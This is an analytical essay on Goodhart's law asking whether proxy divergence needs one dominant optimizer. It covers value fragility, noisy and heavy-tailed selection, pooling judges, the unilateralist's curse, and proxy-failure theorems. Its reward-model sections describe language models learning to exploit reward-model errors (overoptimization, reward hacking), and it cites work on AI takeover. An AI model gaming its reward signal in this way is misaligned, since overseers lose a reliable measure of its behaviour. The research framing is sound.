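# Does Goodhart-style divergence require a single concentrated optimizer?

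## Goodhart's law and what "a single concentrated optimizer" combines

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people pursue the measure itself. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone puts pressure on them for the sake of control. Writers in other fields have since described much the same thing. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) lists cases from economics, academia, machine learning and ecology, and opens with the question of whether they share a mechanism or merely resemble each other. In the standard illustration, one powerful agent maximizes one slightly wrong target. It is less clear what happens when many agents moderately pursue many partly overlapping values, as the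 members of a society do. The answer matters for judging futures that whole civilizations shape.

*Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a long holiday in Europe that a relative of Nguyen's planned with two old friends, John and Shelley. The relative looked forward to museums, operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley wore Fitbits, which count steps. They would not go to the opera because it offered too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more.

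The goal is what somebody wants, or the standard by which they judge an outcome. On this holiday it was presumably a mix of good health and good company. A proxy is a measure or target that people pursue in place of the goal and that correlates with it under ordinary conditions. People who walk more tend to be in better health, so a step count gives some information about health. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth lists other pairs, such as test scores for education, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research, and points out that proxies are useful when the goal is too complicated to measure.

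A proxy can diverge from the goal under selection, meaning any process that favors outcomes scoring high on the proxy. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) model selection with a regulator who cannot act on the goal directly and has only a metric to go by. The regulator sets a threshold and admits only states of the world in which the metric reaches it. A higher threshold means stronger selection. No person has to do the choosing, and they count evolution as selection too, because the survivors of one generation determine which states are likely in the next.

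Their taxonomy has four variants. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggests. In extremal Goodhart, pursuing the proxy moves conditions into a region where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the proxy, or on something linked to it, and the action breaks the connection that made the proxy informative. For example, planners might build so many windmills in one district that the windmills change the wind speeds the plan relied on. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with different goals causes the relation between proxy and goal to collapse.

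The adversarial variant involves a second agent by definition. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category, the rule that a social indicator attracts more corruption the more heavily people rely on it for decisions. They also include the cobra effect, named after a perhaps legendary episode in colonial India in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes to collect the reward. Braganza (2018) argues in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* that any proxy in a competitive social system, such as profit, a hospital's patient volume or a journal's impact factor, becomes a target for the competitors.

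So several agents can spoil a measure together. In these cases, however, they all respond to one measure set by a regulator or a society, and they do the damage through the other three mechanisms: noise, unfamiliar conditions and broken causal links. The open question is whether those mechanisms still separate outcomes from goals when no agent dominates and there is no common measure to game.

### Pressure, concentration and coverage

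The phrase "single concentrated optimizer" combines three separate properties: how strongly the deciding agents select, how few of them there are, and how much of what matters they care about.

Optimization pressure is the strength of selection, and it can be measured in bits. Picking the best of *n* options counts as log2 *n* bits. A family that views two flats and takes the better one applies 1 bit. Each doubling of the options adds 1 bit, so picking the best of 8 flats applies 3 bits and picking the best of 1,024 applies 10. Bits measure how rare the chosen outcome is among the available ones, regardless of the effort or cleverness that went into finding it, so the same unit works for a planner, a market or natural selection.

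Concentration depends on how few agents hold the power to decide outcomes. Manheim and Garrabrant write that the importance of Goodhart effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy. This claim is about the amount of power and leaves open how many agents hold it.

Coverage is the share of goal-relevant features that at least one agent with power cares about. In one of Neth's examples, a university department measures its research by the number of publications and stops caring whether the papers are significant or original. If no other agent with power cares about originality, it is not covered.

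A hypothetical country shows that each property can change while the others stay fixed. It has ten towns, and each town's schools must adopt one of two curricula, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible national plans. Parents care about five features: reading, arithmetic, health, music and friendship. One ministry chooses the plan for the whole country and ranks plans by the national total of reading scores. If it picks the best of 8 random plans, it applies 3 bits of optimization pressure. If it compares all 1,024, it applies 10 bits. The pressure is higher in the second case, but one agent still decides and considers only one of the five features.

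If each town, instead of the ministry, chooses whichever curriculum gives better reading scores in its own schools, each applies only 1 bit of selection, which is very mild. But as long as one town's choice does not affect another's scores, the ten choices together produce the same plan the ministry would have picked out of 1,024, because the total score is highest when each town's score is highest. Mild selection by each agent therefore doesn't guarantee mild selection overall. Ten agents now decide instead of one, but the pressure on the national plan is still 10 bits, coverage is still one in five, and music fares no better.

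Coverage can also change while the other factors stay the same. If the ministry again compares all 1,024 plans but ranks them by the sum of their scores on all five features, one agent still decides and applies 10 bits, and coverage is now five in five. Ten towns can also reach five in five if two of them choose by reading, two by arithmetic, and so on. But no town then cares about more than one feature, and a child who grows up in a reading town may hear very little music. Coverage measures only whether somebody with power cares about a feature, not how the feature fares when it competes with others for time and money.

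The familiar comparison between a lone maximizer and a society changes all three properties at once, because the society has more agents, who usually optimize less hard and care about more things. If the society does better, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference was responsible.

### Value fragility, with one agent and with many

Much of the worry about concentrated optimizers goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009). It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system that shapes it inherits human morals reliably and in detail, along with the "metamorals" by which people revise them. Yudkowsky imagines minds that have nearly all of human value but lack one piece. A mind without boredom finds a single best experience and replays it forever. Another mind wants the feelings that people most enjoy but does not care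 whether they correspond to anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third, which sets no value on subjective experience, makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky admits to not knowing whether such a mind is possible. Summaries often omit that, in the essay, leaving out some single pieces destroys all value while leaving out others does not.

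Each of these minds lacks a feature altogether, so the examples concern incomplete coverage under extreme pressure, with one agent in control. They offer much less evidence about a mind that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. The essay *On the fragility of values* makes roughly the same distinction, arguing that values are fragile in their initial definition but reasonably robust once they are fully defined. A reply to the essay adds that people can produce large quantities of something without aiming at it, as modern economies do with carbon dioxide. On that view, a feature that a mind's values leave out may still survive as a by-product, depending on the case.

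In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Jeffrey Soreff made an early attempt to tie the problem to concentration. Soreff agreed that relentlessly optimizing an imprecisely chosen value function would probably yield a dull universe, but argued that this is possible only if a singleton, meaning one dominant agent, gets and keeps an overwhelming advantage over everything else. Otherwise, Soreff expected competing entities that must constantly outsmart one another, and a world about as complex as living organisms are, for the same reasons. This may be right as a prediction about competition, but it isn't true by definition, since ten towns can exert the same pressure as one ministry. A complex world is also not necessarily a valuable one, as Soreff conceded by allowing that the details might be unwelcome.

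The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has put the idea in a more general form, called value fragility. This is the claim that a future which somebody intensely optimizes for one value system is worth little by a slightly different one. *An Even Deeper Atheism* (Carlsmith 2024) sketches the argument with two utility functions, which give every outcome a number for how good it is. The two may agree closely over the narrow range of outcomes that people ordinarily choose among, but extreme optimization searches a far larger range. If the correlation breaks down there, the best guess for how the top outcome on one function scores on the other is the average over outcomes picked at random. The argument depends on this breakdown, and Carlsmith says that it needs a good deal more on when and why the breakdown happens.

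As it stands, the argument applies to any difference in values, however small, including differences between humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Carlsmith remarks that the two groups are alike even in their thinking styles and blogging communities, but that at the extreme the first seeks bliss and the second seeks nothingness.

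A multipolar version of the claim, also from 2024 and by the same author, has no dominant agent. It supposes a large number of agents, each with values at least slightly different from the evaluator's. According to this version, if all these agents intensely optimize the future for their own values, the result will be very low in value by the evaluator's standards. Since no agent has exactly the evaluator's values, the evaluator can't expect even a small part of the universe to be optimized for them. The objection that one of so many agents is bound to share the evaluator's values doesn't refute the claim, because the claim assumes that none does.

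The author examines the multipolar version without endorsing it, and the case for it depends largely on how the many agents would bargain or divide resources. This version also assumes intense optimization, so it does not apply to a world of mild optimizers, who deliberately stop short of maximizing. In the terms used above, it stipulates low concentration and high pressure but leaves coverage unspecified. Together, the agents might care about nearly everything the evaluator cares about or nearly none of it, and the claim is much more plausible if they care about nearly none of it.

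### Two standards of judgment

An outcome diverges by the members' standard when it departs from what the society's own members want, and by the outsider's standard when it departs from what an outside evaluator values. Suppose the parents in the ten towns want good reading scores and nothing more. The towns then deliver exactly what their residents want, but the outcome diverges by the standard of a visitor who cares most about music. The reverse can also happen. If a city's residents want health but chase step counts, the result may disappoint them and still please a visitor who values well-trodden footpaths.

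The outsider's standard matters most for a civilization that evolved separately from ours. Such a civilization might govern itself very well and achieve everything its members want, and we still wouldn't know whether its future was good in human terms. Yudkowsky's thesis, read literally, implies that it would not be. *Value is Fragile* does give a friendly picture of a galactic civilization, with strange beings who trade in unimaginable goods and form alliances for incomprehensible objectives, but it presents this as what the future looks like if the inheritance from human morals holds. A civilization that evolved elsewhere has no such inheritance, so whatever it shares with human values must come from something else, such as a tendency of natural selection to produce something like pleasure and pain wherever it produces minds. How much it shares is a question about coverage. Since it would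 presumably consist of many agents, none with exactly human values, the multipolar version of value fragility is the one that applies to it.

Strictly speaking, divergence by the outsider's standard is not an instance of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a proxy and "a goal which the optimizer intends", and the inhabitants of another planet do not use their values as a proxy for human ones.

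Suppose agents pursue a function *U* and somebody judges the result by a function *V*. Both functions assign numbers to the same outcomes, and under ordinary conditions they correlate. The question is what happens to the average *V* when outcomes are selected for high *U*. For an official who ranks schools by test scores, *U* is the score and *V* is education. For a distant civilization, *U* is its own values and *V* is ours. The calculation is the same whether or not the agents ever intended *V*.

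The two cases differ in the chance of correction. An official who wants students to be educated has a reason to change the measure if he notices that test scores no longer track education. But a civilization that fulfills its own values has no reason to change course for an outsider's sake, however far the results diverge from what the outsider values, unless its own values include respect for those of other beings.

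## Selecting on a noisy measure: one judge and many judges

A school choosing a teacher from several applicants often has only their interview scores to go by. A score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as being asked a question the applicant happened to have prepared. The school should therefore expect the top scorer to be a somewhat worse teacher than the score suggests. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the simplest and most fundamental of their variants, because nobody who uses an inexact measure can avoid it.

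The size of the shortfall follows from a short calculation. Let the proxy be the sum of the goal and an error, here ability and luck, and measure all three from their averages. Suppose that goal and error are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they also have the same variance, the usual measure of spread, then nothing distinguishes them statistically, and on average each accounts for half of any given score. If the goal has three times the variance of the error, we can think of the score as the sum of four independent parts with equal variance, three of which make up the goal. Each part accounts on average for a quarter of the score, and the goal for three quarters. In general:

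expected goal = proxy score × var(goal) / (var(goal) + var(error))

The fraction is the same for every score, so it does not depend on how strongly the school selects. The figures below assume that ability and luck each have a variance of 1.

| Applicants | Optimization pressure | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 2.01 | 1.01 |
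| 1,024 | 10 bits | 4.59 | 2.30 |

Luck makes up half of the winner's apparent advantage in every row. The shortfall appears even when the school picks the better of two applicants, which is about the mildest selection possible. But the winner's ability also rises with the number of applicants, so the school does better with 1,024 than with 8. With errors of this kind, even a weak optimizer produces some divergence, but a powerful one still achieves more of the goal.

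The score does become less informative about the applicants who remain. The correlation between score and ability is 0.71 across all applicants in the example but only 0.30 among the top 1%, because their scores lie close together while their abilities still vary widely. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this situation benign because the expected goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, even though the correlation tends to zero. The correlation can also persist under very strict selection, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) showed in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the goal's, their approximation implies that the measure stays informative up to roughly 72 bits of selection.

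Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the strong assumption that goal and error are independent. If the two have covariance *c*, the goal's share of a high score becomes (var(goal) + *c*) / (var(goal) + var(error) + 2*c*). With a goal variance of 3 and an error variance of 1, the share is 75% when *c* is zero, 67% when *c* is 1 and 83% when *c* is −0.5. The share can be negative, so that selection makes things worse from the start, but only if the measure already correlates negatively with the goal under ordinary conditions, and nobody would choose such a measure as a proxy.

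### Errors with heavy tails

The strength of selection matters much more when very large errors are fairly common. Suppose a clerk records applicants' marks, which run from 0 to 100, but mistakenly enters 999 for one applicant in 1,000. All other entries reflect ability exactly. The school hires the applicant with the highest entry and draws lots if there is a tie. With 10 applicants, the new teacher is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in ability. With 100 applicants, the average rises to 2.3. With 1,000, it falls to 1.2, because the school now hires someone with a faulty entry more often than not. With 10,000, the new teacher is on average no better than an applicant drawn at random.

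A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that what happened to the school happens quite generally when only options whose proxy score passes a threshold are selected. If the error is independent of the goal and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected goal returns to what it was without selection as the threshold rises. An enormous score is then almost always the result of an enormous error, so it is almost no evidence about the goal. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail, and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold rises.

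Since the goal first rises and later returns to its average, further selection must do harm somewhere in between. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why for a goal with a fixed maximum. To pass a high threshold, an option needs an error large enough to cover the gap between its true worth and the threshold, so worse options need larger errors. If the error is exponential, options that pass exceed the threshold by the same amount on average, whatever error they needed. Their scores are then unrelated to their true worth, and the goal stays level as selection continues. If the error follows a power law, the average excess is proportional to the error needed. In one of their examples the ratio is two thirds, so an option that needed an error of 3 exceeds the threshold by 2 on average, and one that needed an error of 6 exceeds it by 4. The worst options that pass therefore tend to get the highest scores,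 and selecting harder favors them.

The outcome depends on whether the goal or the error has the heavier tail. If both have the same distribution, with a finite average, then by symmetry each accounts for half of the score on average, however heavy the tails are. If the goal has the heavier tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the proxy becomes an excellent guide to the goal among the very highest scores. Even when the error has the heavier tail, harm can appear only under strong selection. In one case where the goal also follows a power law, they find harm only at about 22 bits of selection, or one option in four million, compared with around 8 bits when the goal is bounded and the errors are equally small.

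They also offer a rule of thumb for errors with thick tails. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. The rule would be far too cautious for normally distributed errors, where stricter selection keeps helping. It is often impossible to tell from a few hundred ordinary cases which kind of error a measure has, because the difference lies in cases too rare to have appeared.

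In the cases so far, selection at worst leaves the goal no better than average. It can leave the goal worse than average if large errors occur mainly where the goal is poor. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case of this kind in which selection drives the goal down to its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a more realistic case, a recommendation algorithm whose designers underestimate how addictive its recommendations are. Measured and true user satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8 across 100,000 candidate algorithms. The candidate with the highest measured score, about 61,000, had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was about 56,500. El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge that a toy model like this is suggestive at most.

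Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a language model's answers. Over tens of thousands of texts, the scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one test was ambiguous. This suggests that the two models' errors were light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors were independent of the goal. Heavy-tailed errors may be more likely in societies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that heavy tails are common in economics, finance and networks, and they suspect that feedback loops, in which a decision changes the conditions it was based on, produce them.

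### Pooling many judges

So far a single judge has done the scoring. Suppose instead that *N* judges score every option and the school uses their average. Each judge's error has variance *v*, and any two judges' errors have correlation *r*. We can split each error into a part that all judges share, with variance *rv*, and a private part with variance (1 − *r*)*v*. Averaging leaves the shared part untouched and divides the variance of the private part by *N*, so the error variance of the average is:

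*v* [*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*]

If the goal and each judge's error have a variance of 1, selecting with a single judge loses 50% of the apparent gain to error. A hundred judges with independent errors lose only about 1%, but if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they lose about 23%. Ten such judges lose 27%, and even a million lose at least 23%. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses the same formula in inverted form to show that the accuracy of a pooled group of models stops improving once their errors correlate. A hundred judges with a correlation of 0.3 are about as accurate as 3.3 independent ones.

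A large group that pools its judgments can suffer far less from regressional Goodhart than a single judge, even if the group selects just as hard. The benefit depends on the judges making different errors, so pooling may help little even among millions of people if they all read the same newspaper.

Averaging also helps less with heavy-tailed errors than the variance formula suggests. Suppose three clerks enter every applicant's mark, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing 999, and the school averages the three entries. One slip is enough to lift a file above all correct ones, and three clerks give each file three chances for a slip. With 1,000 applicants, a faulty file therefore ranks first 95% of the time, compared with 63% for a single clerk. If the school instead takes the middle of the same three entries, two clerks must slip on the same file, and a faulty file ranks first only 0.3%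 of the time. Majka and El-Mhamdi list ways of combining several proxies among the problems their theory leaves open.

### What happened when researchers pooled reward models

Machine learning researchers have tested pooling under strong selection, because a language model trained to score highly with a reward model also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. An obvious remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models.

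Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, replaced human judgment with a 7-billion-parameter reward model so that they could measure the goal exactly. They trained much smaller reward models on its preferences, in groups of five that differed only in their random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers of a training run. In some runs they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They then had a language model write up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, which amounts to nearly 14 bits of selection. Ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones.

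With noisy labels, averaging the five scores still led to overoptimization, meaning that the true score eventually fell while the measured one rose. This did not happen when Coste and colleagues used the lowest of the five scores or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among them. In a second set of experiments, they trained the language model itself against the scores. These two methods again reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty that kept the language model close to its original behavior.

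In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from human raters. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they built 25 reward models by pretraining five models from scratch and fine-tuning each five times. The 25 had similar accuracy on familiar data but disagreed once the language model had learned to produce unusual answers, and they disagreed more if they came from different pretraining runs. In one test with summaries of Reddit posts, selecting with a single reward model produced a better summary than the original language model 85.3% of the time. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one with five separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%. The pooling formula predicts this ordering if separate pretraining makes errors less correlated.

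All members of the ensemble shared some errors. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data for a chat assistant were lists, and the raters did not favor them. After training against the ensemble, roughly half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the language model had moved to kinds of text where all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way. This is partly extremal Goodhart, and it explains why a correlation measured on ordinary answers can understate how much error the judges will share after selection.

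Later work has mostly confirmed this mixed picture. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) made pooling more efficient by using a single reward model with three output heads, which did about as well as three complete models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a theorem on how fast an averaged ensemble converges if its members come from one distribution, such as repeated training runs. But averaging does not remove errors that are typical of that distribution. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used more diverse judges: the language model in training and three fixed models from other developers. The averaged reward was smoother than a single judge's, but with extended training it kept rising while the language model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

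Researchers have since measured how much error language models share as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models had a mean error correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Some of this overlap may only reflect hard questions, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes about its own finding that 32 models all disagreed with the human answer on as many as 38 items of one dataset.

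These panels judged fixed sets of questions, and nobody was searching for answers that would fool them. Under strong selection, large errors that every judge makes on the same answer matter most, and these can be rare enough to barely affect the average correlation. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise correlations between models cannot determine how often all of them fail together.

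### When anyone may act alone

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate what can go wrong when any member of a group can take an action that affects everybody.

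In their model, all agents share a single goal and care only about the common good. Each estimates the value of the same act, with an independent error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the act's true value is −1 and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of mistaking the act for a good one. The probability that at least one of *N* agents does so is 1 − 0.84^*N*, which is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

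This is an unusually pure case of regressional Goodhart, because all the agents judge the same act and their estimates differ only in the error. When a school compares applicants, by contrast, high scores reflect both ability and luck. Here the most favorable estimate is simply the one with the most favorable error. The highest of five estimates of this harmful act averages +0.16, and the highest of ten averages +0.54. Each agent only compares one act with doing nothing, so the selection comes from the number of agents rather than from a hard search by any of them.

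A group of five can use other decision rules. The following figures compare several rules, with the same independent errors, for one act with a true value of −1 and another with a true value of +1.

| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one agent | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One agent chosen in advance | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| The average of the five estimates | 1% | 99% |
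| All five together | 0.01% | 42% |

The agents have the same information in every row, so the decision rule determines whether adding agents helps. If the group grows from five to ten, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead rises to 82% when any agent may act alone, but falls below 0.1% when the group acts on the average estimate. Requiring unanimity creates the opposite problem, because any one agent can block a beneficial act by mistake. Bostrom and colleagues treat such cases as the same curse in reverse and give the UN Security Council veto as an example, although they note that some vetoes reflect national interests.

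When agents share errors, pooling their estimates helps less, but the unilateralist's curse is also less severe. If the correlation between the five agents' errors rises from 0 to 0.3, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead falls from 58% to 48% when anyone may act, and rises from 1% to about 7% when they average their estimates. If the errors are identical, five agents are no different from one, and both chances are 16%. The choice between pooling opinions well and letting everybody act alone therefore matters most in a society with very diverse opinions.

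Agents who understand their situation can also protect themselves without voting or even communicating. An agent's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, which means all the others have judged the act less favorably. Agents who take this into account demand a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, where a typical act is as likely to be good as bad, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* therefore objects to the common belief that the curse afflicts agents however rational they are. Real people may not be able to make this adjustment, because it requires at least a rough idea of how many others could act and how independent their judgments are.

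The historical record is a harder problem for anyone who wants to discourage unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues admit that much progress came from mavericks and dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this admission. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that other pressures, such as deference to the Church, once held people back so strongly that the curse may have moved societies closer to the right amount of initiative. They think these pressures may have largely disappeared in science, where originality now wins prizes.

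## Pushing conditions outside the familiar range: how much pressure it takes

Extremal Goodhart requires conditions to change, whereas noise can separate a measure from its goal even when they stay the same. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, people rely on too simple a model of how the measure relates to the goal. In the second, their model is correct for the conditions they know, but the relation is different under other conditions.

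Fertilizer illustrates the oversimplified model. Suppose *x* sacks of fertilizer raise a field's harvest by 10*x* − *x*² bushels, and farmers have never tried more than 1 sack. The squared term applies from the start, but over that range it is too small to notice, and the rule "9 bushels per sack" is never wrong by more than a quarter of a bushel. A farmer who trusts the rule and spreads 5 sacks gains 25 bushels instead of the predicted 45, though 25 is the largest gain possible. With 10 sacks the gain is zero, and with 12 the harvest is 24 bushels smaller than with no fertilizer at all.

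To illustrate the change of regime, suppose a ferry company judges each crossing by its number of passengers. Up to 200, each additional passenger means one more person gets across, but with 201 the ferry capsizes. Records of crossings with 50 to 180 passengers fit the company's rule exactly, and the company couldn't find the limit from any amount of such data. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limits, so the relation between measured wind and damage changes there.

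Even slight selection on a noisy measure causes some loss, but the ferry company loses nothing until passenger 201 boards, so the amount of pressure matters a great deal here.

### When the proxy is roughly right everywhere

Suppose a guidebook rates hotels from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 2 points. If the best hotel deserves a 90, its rating is at least 88. The top-rated hotel must also have a rating of at least 88, so it deserves at least 86. In general, if the proxy and the goal never differ by more than *e*, the option that scores highest on the proxy falls at most 2*e* short of the best option on the goal. This limit is the same whether a guest searches ten hotels or a million.

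The alignment researcher John Wentworth gave this argument in a comment on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, with the slogan that Goodhart is about generalization, not approximation. In one of his examples, Soviet planners rewarded nail factories for the number of nails they made, and the factories turned out huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. The count of such nails did not even roughly measure what the planners wanted. Serious failure therefore requires conditions in which the proxy is badly wrong and enough pressure to reach them.

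A proxy can also work without meeting Wentworth's condition. For example, normally distributed errors have no upper limit, but a school that selects harder on interview scores with such errors still gets better teachers.

*Bounding Goodhart's Law* similarly argues that giving the right things the wrong value is not too bad, but giving the wrong things a high value is. A reply to the post objects that assuming a limit on the error that holds everywhere seems very unrealistic. The objection is fair, since people can check a proxy only under conditions they can observe or simulate. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that training never produces a model that fully satisfies its specified objective, and that the inevitable gap between proxy and intended goal makes general-purpose AI a candidate for strong Goodhart failure. But the guidebook also has an inevitable gap, and it does little harm.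 The harm depends on how large the gap is at its worst and whether anybody's choices lead to that point.

### Unlimited power and a very small disagreement

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies what can happen when a proxy is accurate almost everywhere. In its model, researchers train an agent until its values pass a test of similarity to human values, and the agent then optimizes the world.

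They define an optimizer as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution over states of the world and a power *k* of zero or more, and returns a new distribution. With *k* at zero, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the target's expected value. As *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its highest possible value, and the target's expected value approaches that maximum. (If the target has an upper and a lower limit, these last two conditions are equivalent.)

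One example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's probability by e^(*k* × the state's value), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. This multiplies the likelihood of a state worth 1, relative to a state worth 0.9, by 2.7 when *k* is 10 and by about 22,000 when *k* is 100. The definition requires a single target, but it describes only how outcomes shift, so one agent or many could produce the shift.

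In Theorem 5.1, a state of the world is a point in a box with any number of dimensions, which could stand for the positions of all the world's atoms. Human values and the agent's values, which serve as the proxy, are continuous functions that both range from 0 to 1. The proxy passes a test if, on a randomly drawn state, the probability that the two functions differ by more than α is below β, where α and β can be set as close to zero as desired. The theorem states that, for every human value function, some proxy passes this test and is still catastrophic, meaning that expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as *k* grows without limit, whatever the optimizer and starting distribution.

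The proof builds the proxy by adding a spike of height 1 to the human value function at the state people consider worst. The spike can be so thin that random draws almost never land on it. After some further adjustments, the spike is the proxy's highest point, so unlimited optimization ends there. Wentworth's bound doesn't prevent this, because the test allows large errors in a tiny region. If the researchers could rule out differences above α everywhere, even unlimited optimization would lose at most 2α of human value.

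In a finite world, the proxy needs to be wrong about only one state, provided that people consider no state perfect. If they do consider some states perfect, a fully catastrophic proxy generally has to be wrong about each of those as well. Imagine a million states that people value at evenly spaced amounts from 0 to 0.9, and a proxy that agrees about all of them except the worst, which it values at 1. Picking the state with the highest proxy value out of *n* random ones then has these results:

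| Optimization pressure | States compared | Chance of the worst state | Expected human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1 | 1 in a million | 0.45 |
| 3 bits | 8 | 8 in a million | 0.80 |
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 0.1% | 0.90 |
| 15 bits | 32,768 | 3% | 0.87 |
| 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 65% | 0.32 |
| 23 bits | 8,388,608 | over 99.9% | under 0.001 |

With 10 bits of optimization pressure, pursuing the proxy works almost as well as pursuing the goal itself. Serious harm occurs only when the search is wide enough to find a one-in-a-million state, which takes about 20 bits.

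The theorem covers only the limit of unlimited power, and it shows that a catastrophic proxy exists, not how likely one is. Cross and colleagues say their spiked proxy is not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with human values. Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible proxy. One could assume that simpler functions are more likely, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe them. Cross and colleagues note that the choice of language can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small. They also prove a result about proxies that respond to everything people care about but weigh it differently.

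### Similar values and distant ones

The pressure that divergence requires also depends on how different the values are. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, suggests that optimization doesn't have to be extreme if one agent has human values and another wants paperclips. Even mild pursuit of human values produces few paperclips, and even mild pursuit of paperclips produces little that people value. But Carlsmith points out that these values are much more than slightly different, and worries that constantly using paperclips as the example makes fragility look more plausible than it is.

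When values are more similar, pursuing them mildly leads more easily to similar behavior. Carlsmith gives the example of total utilitarianism, which favors the largest sum of well-being, and average utilitarianism, which favors the highest average. If the population is fixed, the two rank all options the same way, because the average is the total divided by a constant. But if a civilization can choose between 10 billion people with a well-being of 8 each and a trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, the totals are 80 billion and a trillion, so total utilitarianism favors the larger population while average utilitarianism favors the smaller one. Carlsmith concludes that some extremity is important to the case for fragility, because it breaks the correlation between similar values, but considers it an open question how much extremity each difference in values requires.

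For some pairs of values, no amount of pressure is harmful. An agent that wants at least one paperclip isn't harmed by one that wants as many as possible. People who mainly want to prevent suffering may also be fairly content with a universe full of paperclips or rocks.

The first question for an outsider judging a distant civilization is whether its values correlate with the outsider's under ordinary conditions. If they don't, extreme conditions have no correlation to break, and mild pursuit of those values by many agents could disappoint the outsider as much as intense pursuit by one.

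### Measured peaks

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the paper the blog post introduces, studies programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. In a wide range of simulated environments, training on an imperfect proxy reward often improved the true result at first and then made it worse. In the blog post's geometric explanation, the program's possible strategies form a shape with flat sides, and training moves through this shape in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

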